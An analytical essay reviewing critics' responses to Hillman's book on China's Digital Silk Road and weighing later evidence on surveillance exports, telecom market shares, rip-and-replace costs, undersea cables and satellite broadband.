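Hudson values Hillman's tracking of Chinese projects in places as different as Africa and Montana, and his explanation of why isolated communities care so much about a reliable connection. Flight Lieutenant Ethan Haylock, reviewing the book for the Royal Air Force's *Air and Space Power Review*, thinks it helps a general reader see how hardware leads to influence over standards and data, and he recommends it to all military professionals. He supports Hillman's observations by citing Britain's decisions to remove Huawei from its 5G networks by 2027 and to ban TikTok from government devices. Those decisions show that the British government shares Hillman's worry, but they don't show that the worry is justified.

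Kirkus calls the book "a cogent warning" and welcomes its rebuttal of the idea that connection brings freedom. Politicon praises its empirical evidence on the strengths and weaknesses of Chinese projects, which goes beyond what the suppliers advertise. Gibson also accepts the warning, but suspects the outcome may depend on China itself, and on whether Xi's personal rule ends as badly as Mao's did.

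Some of these reviewers are less cautious than Hillman. Hudson writes that the goal of the Digital Silk Road is "global and hegemonic". Hillman does think China has large ambitions. He told Chater that the common thread is to make China less reliant on foreign technology and other countries more reliant on China's. But a country can want customers to depend on it without planning to rule the whole system, and a "set of activities" that nobody certifies would be an odd way to carry out a single hegemonic plan. Hudson also calls China the world's biggest provider of "digital technology", whereas Hillman's 2019 commentary made that claim about communications technology. The difference is large, as Hudson's own figures for American market value show.

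Kirkus similarly writes of the need to "contain" Chinese expansion. Hillman wants to block some projects, but he said in his commentary for CSIS that others "should be welcomed as promoting growth and development".

Sadia Basharat Wasti, writing in Pakistan's *IPRI Journal* in 2023, took almost the opposite message from the book. She calls it well balanced and reports that Hillman wants democracies and emerging markets to "collaborate with China" on research and open technical standards. CORE, however, is meant to compete with China. Her passage on Iraq and Afghanistan also matches Hudson's earlier review nearly word for word, so her account is a poor guide to what Hillman wrote.

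### Whether Hillman neglects development

The fullest criticism comes from Anwer (2023), a researcher at a Pakistani policy institute, in *Review*, for the website *E-International Relations*. She calls the book well researched but argues that its focus on security leaves readers unaware of what poorer countries gain. Chinese companies have sold them technology at prices Western suppliers did not offer, and helped build online government services and digital systems for schools, farms and hospitals. Her most specific example is a Chinese artificial intelligence system that helped hospitals, including some in Ecuador, diagnose Covid-19.

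Hillman has a partial answer. He repeatedly says that Chinese equipment is cheap and reaches places that Western companies ignored, and he blames those companies for the gap. He told Congress that telecommunications systems are "neither inherently good nor bad" and that judging their effects requires a close look at local conditions. He told Chater that competition benefits developing countries because a second offer helps them negotiate a better deal.

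Even so, much of Anwer's criticism holds. When Hillman puts economics before security, he is mainly explaining how the United States could win customers. He explains why a town or a ministry buys Chinese equipment, but he does not weigh what people gained from it against the risks he describes. He reports that Huawei may have supplied most of Africa's 4G networks, but does not say how many Africans could get online as a result or what that was worth to them.

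Anwer has not done this accounting either. She makes the large claims that the Digital Silk Road reduces inequality and supports political stability, but the Ecuadorian example is far from enough to establish them.

Anwer also thinks Hillman's conclusions are too firm for such a fast-changing field. She quotes his statement that China's rise "has completely reversed a causal arrow that guided US foreign policy". She is right about that sentence, because if technology is neither good nor bad in itself, it is hard to see how China could have "completely" reversed technology's political effect. The criticism is less fair to the book as a whole, since Hillman's main forecast is about what China "could" gain, and he told Congress that its dominance was "far from assured". Anwer's objection that "nothing is permanent in politics" would also rule out almost any conclusion, including her own.

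### Whether the book is alarmist or vague

*The World Today*, a magazine published by the British institute Chatham House, called Hillman's account "alarmist" in the summary line above El Kadi's article *Are we caught in China's web?* (2021). El Kadi opens by accepting much of Hillman's starting point: Chinese companies have built infrastructure that millions of people use, and China is likely to have more influence over the internet.

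It fits Hillman's language better than his forecast. He gives nearly as much attention to Chinese failures as to Chinese gains, and he warns of American "overreaction" near the end of the book. But he also writes of "network wars", and he offered Congress "a tour of the battlefield". He borrows the phrase "the worst possible day" from an earlier article about Huawei to describe what Beijing could do to an adversary in a crisis. He presents this as a possibility but does not say how likely it is, so a reader cannot tell how much weight to give it compared with the better-documented problems of debt and poor maintenance.

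Table.Media found "many exciting details" in the book but thought it gave a vague picture of the Digital Silk Road and its implications. Hillman largely concedes this criticism. He readily admits that the programme has no clear boundaries, and China's failure to define it is not his fault.

Hillman admits that the Digital Silk Road is vaguely defined, but without criteria for what belongs to it, nobody can say how many projects it has, how many have failed, or which ones Chinese companies would have pursued anyway. His argument is stronger when he narrows the subject to something researchers can count, such as Huawei's cloud deals with foreign governments. The vagueness most weakens his broadest claim, that all these sales add up to a strategy, because some of the companies may simply have been looking for customers.

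## Where Hillman and his critics disagree, and the evidence since 2021

There are now five years of evidence on Hillman's forecasts. The broadest recent survey is Chilukuri and Scanlon's *Countering the Digital Silk Road* (2025), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US security think tank, after more than 40 interviews and visits to Indonesia, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia. Their figures are useful, but they wrote the report to help Washington compete with China and thank Hillman for comments on a draft, so their agreement with him is not independent confirmation.

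### Data and leverage

Against Hillman's warnings of spying and coercion, sceptics argue that most of the spying cases are unproven and that American suppliers pose similar risks.

The African Union's headquarters is still the best-known case. The French newspaper *Le Monde*, citing unnamed sources, reported that data from the building was transferred to Shanghai every night. China's ambassador to the African Union called the report absurd, and Moussa Faki Mahamat, who chaired the organisation's commission, also said it was false. Chilukuri and Scanlon mention neither denial and present the transfers as fact. Unnamed sources are not decisive, and neither is Faki's denial, because he had reason not to embarrass the government that paid for his headquarters. Server logs or an examination by independent technicians could settle whether the data went to Shanghai, though perhaps not who ordered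 the transfers.

A supplier can also obtain data with the customer's agreement, without a back door. The Chinese company CloudWalk made a deal with Zimbabwe's government to build a national facial recognition system and gained access to the country's database of faces in return. According to Chilukuri and Scanlon, this helped CloudWalk improve its software, because Chinese databases contain few similar faces. Hillman predicted this kind of commercial gain. The deal does not establish whether the Chinese state received any of the data.

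There is less evidence of coercion. The closest case is the 2026 threat to deactivate the transponders on Nigeria's satellite, but it arose from a disputed debt rather than a political demand. Chilukuri and Scanlon also report that Beijing has threatened to withhold aid or financing from governments that tried to exclude Chinese vendors. That is pressure, but China was using its money to protect its suppliers rather than using their networks to win other concessions.

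The clearest example of a network owner's power comes from the United States. In March 2025, Elon Musk wrote that Ukraine's entire front line would collapse if he turned Starlink off, a remark that Chilukuri and Scanlon treat as a threat. It alarmed other governments considering the service. The episode makes Hillman's argument that owning a network gives political leverage more believable, but his claim about Beijing still lacks a case in which China cut off a customer's network, or threatened to, to win a political concession.

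### The cost of leaving a supplier

Lock-in is easier to measure, because the United States has been paying small carriers to remove equipment made by Huawei and by ZTE, China's second-largest maker of telecommunications equipment. Congress created the programme in 2020 and first gave it $1.9 billion. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecommunications regulator, approved cost estimates of $4.98 billion, according to its *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). It could not cover the difference until Congress let it borrow $3.08 billion in December 2024. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction* (2026) reports that the FCC repaid the loan in September 2026 with money from an auction of radio frequencies.

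The FCC tracks progress by application, and one carrier can file several. By June 2026, carriers with two million customers or fewer had finished the work for 53 of their 126 applications, or 42 percent, and the FCC had approved claims for $1.49 billion. Most of the other applications had received extensions beyond the May deadline. In their latest updates, 35 percent of carriers reported trouble getting replacement equipment, about twice the share six months earlier. Others blamed labour shortages, weather or slow permits.

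These figures support Hillman's view that leaving a supplier is slow and expensive. Six years after the law, carriers had completed fewer than half of the projects, even with a rich country's government paying. But lack of money had caused much of the delay. Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026) notes that the FCC had counted only 13 completed projects in December 2025, so the total quadrupled in six months once full funding was in place.

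A more patient operator would also pay less than the programme's cost suggests. American carriers had to discard equipment that still worked. An operator that waits until its masts and switches wear out has to buy new ones anyway, so its extra cost is the difference in price plus the cost of fitting a new supplier's equipment into the old network.

By 2025 only 17 countries had fully banned Huawei or ZTE from their 5G networks, according to Chilukuri and Scanlon, and many countries with restrictions had exempted existing contracts. Dependence can also grow after the first sale. Brazilian industry experts told Chilukuri and Scanlon that several cities had agreed to operating fees they could not sustain for Chinese digital systems. The suppliers usually kept the basic price and added services, such as flood monitoring, which gave the city more for its money but also more to replace if it changed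 suppliers.

### Who buys surveillance technology, and what it does

In the debate over surveillance, some argue that China is exporting repression, while others argue that governments buy the tools for things they already want to do. Hillman found both motives among buyers, and his position is somewhere between the two.

Research on Africa has tended to emphasize the role of the buyers. In *The Impact of Chinese Tech Provision on Civil Liberties in Africa*, Gagliardone (2020) attributes the alarm over safe cities partly to real abuses and partly to untested assumptions. Jili reviews the literature on Nairobi and Addis Ababa and examines how local demand contributes to the spread of surveillance.

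Chilukuri and Scanlon are less careful on this point. They use the CSIS safe city data to conclude that illiberal governments are the likeliest buyers, but omit the finding that income predicted a purchase about as well as regime type did. CSIS found that 71 percent of Huawei's agreements were in countries rated "partly free" or "not free". More than half of all countries had those ratings, so the figure shows a tilt towards illiberal buyers, but not a very large one.

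Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, tested the tilt more rigorously. They searched company announcements and news reports for sales of surveillance AI, mainly facial recognition, from 2008 to 2021, and found 1,636 deals between 36 exporting and 136 importing countries. China had 250 of these and the United States 215. To separate surveillance from trade in general, they compared the deals with trade in other advanced technologies, such as robotics.

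China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, after the researchers allowed for its other technology exports. American sales showed no such pattern. When political unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy rose by one standard deviation, a measure of its usual variation, the chance that the country bought surveillance AI from China that year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. Mature democracies' purchases did not rise with unrest, and neither did purchases from the United States.

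The timing suggests that governments turn to Chinese surveillance when they feel threatened, but it does not show that the technology made them more repressive. Elections became less free and fair in countries that bought Chinese systems during unrest, but a similar, less certain pattern appeared among buyers of American systems. Beraja and colleagues suggest that a government's effort to tighten control may explain both the purchases and the decline. They also know the value of only about 5 percent of the deals, and they cannot tell from an announcement how the police used what they bought.

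Carter and Carter, in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (2025), come closer to measuring the effect. They studied 153 Huawei projects, worth about $1.6 billion, in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. They used data from countries without such projects to estimate what would have happened in each recipient country without Huawei. The projects led to more digital surveillance, internet shutdowns, website blocking and repression of people for what they posted in autocracies, but Carter and Carter found none of these effects in democracies.

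They attribute the difference to courts, legislatures, the press and civil society. Costa Rica was the fourth-largest recipient of Huawei projects. When its president set up a unit that gathered confidential personal data, prosecutors raided his offices and he disbanded the unit. In Uganda, Huawei engineers reportedly helped the police intercept the messages of the opposition politician Bobi Wine, though Huawei denied this.

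The study counts a wide range of countries as democracies. CDDRL, a Stanford University research centre, summarises it in *Huawei and Global Authoritarianism*, which notes that democracies whose elected leaders have weakened their institutions, such as India, seem more likely to shut down the internet or monitor the media. Chilukuri and Scanlon don't mention democracies when they cite what is apparently the same study as proof that Chinese technology enables repression.

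The two statistical studies differ on which governments buy Chinese technology. Carter and Carter found that Huawei's projects went mainly to populous and poorer countries and to those already receiving Chinese aid. After accounting for such factors, they found that autocracies were no more likely than democracies to get the projects. The studies probably differ because they cover different products. Nearly every government wants a cheap telephone network, but facial recognition appeals more to governments that fear protests.

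Together, the studies suggest that Chinese technology can make governments better at silencing their opponents, even if they already wanted to do so before they bought it. However, the Huawei data end in 2017, before many of the sales that worry Hillman, and neither study shows whether a European or American system would have had the same effect. To find out, researchers would need police records from similar governments that use different suppliers. Even those records might not allow a clean comparison, because buyers mix products. The police in São Paulo, for example, have combined facial recognition software from the French company Thales with Hikvision and Dahua hardware.

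Buyers can also change their minds. The Philippines agreed in 2018 to a $400 million Huawei system with 12,000 cameras, which a Chinese state bank was to finance. Legislators objected on privacy and security grounds, and the government cancelled the project in 2022.

### China's position in each market

Hillman thought China could become the world's main network provider, while his more sceptical readers doubted that Chinese companies' sales were coherent enough to give China that role. Market figures can show which companies are ahead, but "network" covers several quite different businesses.

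| Layer | Picture in 2021 | Chilukuri and Scanlon's figures, mostly 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile network equipment | Huawei strong in developing countries, but its revenue falling | Huawei 31% of the world market, ZTE 11%, Nokia 15%, Ericsson 13% |
| Surveillance cameras | Hikvision and Dahua: nearly 40% | Hikvision and Dahua: 60% of sales |
| Undersea cables | Three non-Chinese suppliers: nearly 90% | HMN Technologies: 7% of all cable infrastructure |
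| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft and Google: over half | The same three: over 60%; Alibaba and Tencent: 6% |
| Low-earth-orbit broadband | China behind its Western rivals | Starlink: about 7,875 active satellites; China: fewer than 800 |

Huawei has survived, and together with ZTE it has over 40 percent of the market for mobile network equipment, though this includes sales in China, where foreign competitors have a small share. Restrictions in rich countries have pushed Chinese suppliers to compete harder elsewhere. In late 2024 Ericsson's chief executive warned of much stronger competition from them in Latin America and Europe, and expected the company to lose more contracts on price.

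The camera figures suggest an even larger gain, although the two estimates may not measure quite the same thing. Counts of smart cities are even less reliable. Chilukuri and Scanlon credit Huawei with 160 in one passage and more than 700 in another, which suggests that their sources define "smart city" differently.

China has made much less progress with undersea cables. The Chinese company HMN Technologies built nearly one in five new cables between 2020 and 2024, but the research company TeleGeography expects HMN's share of all cable infrastructure to shrink to about 5 percent. American pressure is a likely reason. The United States and its allies used sanctions and financial incentives to keep HMN out of Sea-Me-We 6, a cable between Asia and Europe. American technology companies now own or lease almost half of the world's undersea cable capacity.

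American companies also dominate cloud computing worldwide, but less so in some of the markets that concern Hillman. Chinese providers run most of the active cloud regions (clusters of data centres) in Indonesia and Singapore, by Chilukuri and Scanlon's count. Regions vary in size, so Chinese providers may not have most of the customers.

The gap is widest in satellites. The CNAS report gives two totals for China; the table uses the higher one, and the lower, from the report's chart, is 141. SpaceSail, the leading Chinese company in low-Earth-orbit broadband, has lost 14 percent of its recently launched satellites, compared with under 0.5 percent for Starlink. It has nevertheless signed an agreement with Brazil's state telecommunications company and is negotiating with more than 30 governments, some of which have clashed with Starlink.

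Chilukuri and Scanlon conclude that China leads in telecommunications and smart cities, while the United States and its allies lead in cables, cloud computing, satellites and artificial intelligence. Artificial intelligence has become a larger part of China's digital diplomacy since Hillman wrote, according to DFRLab's *AI cooperation under the shadow of China’s Digital Silk Road* (2026). American companies had the strongest models, but many buyers in poorer countries want cheap models they can adapt, such as the open models that Chinese companies offer.

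China is therefore the main supplier of only some parts of the world's networks. It is strongest in the equipment that people and city governments use directly, and weaker in the cables and data centres that carry and store their data. This seriously limits Hillman's forecast, because much of the power he describes would come from controlling several layers at once.

The state's role has also changed. Only 16 countries signed agreements specifically to join the Digital Silk Road, none of them since 2020, compared with at least 146 for the Belt and Road Initiative. The name now appears less often in Chinese policy documents. Lending to both programmes by the two main state policy banks fell by 86 percent between 2016 and 2024, and private companies have become much larger investors. Chilukuri and Scanlon call the result "state enabled" rather than state directed. Huawei alone received nearly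 $800 million in government grants in 2024, which helps it offer low prices abroad.

They argue that the label "Digital Silk Road" has largely disappeared because the programme succeeded and became part of China's wider policy. That may be right, but things would look much the same if the programme had faded and its companies had kept looking for customers. Evidence that Beijing had steered companies towards unprofitable but strategically useful projects would make a much stronger case for a strategy than sales figures can.

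### Open RAN and Starlink as alternatives

Open RAN has not yet become the affordable alternative that Hillman wanted. It can perform worse than a network from a single supplier, is harder to assemble and lacks the savings of large-scale production. Congress authorised $1.5 billion to support it in 2022 but took back $850 million in July 2025, and most of the federal investment had gone to projects inside the United States. Hillman had warned that the technology might need up to a decade, so it is too early to call it a failure. But an African operator choosing a network today has few cheap alternatives to Huawei.

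Starlink has done much better. By 2025 it claimed more than 6 million users in 140 countries and territories, and demand was so strong in some places that it had to stop accepting new customers. But about 2.6 billion people still lacked reliable internet access, and many of Starlink's users live in rich countries. Starlink has also had disputes with regulators in South Africa, Malaysia, Brazil and Kazakhstan, so the diplomatic help with landing rights that Hillman proposed still looks useful.

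He also wanted development banks to help low-income customers pay for satellite service. *Financing the future of connectivity* (2026), by the American think tank the Atlantic Council, finds that democratic governments have yet to use their development finance in a way that can credibly compete with China's. They have concentrated on undersea cables, large tower projects and narrow technical schemes, and have largely neglected the "last mile", the final connection between a network and its users.
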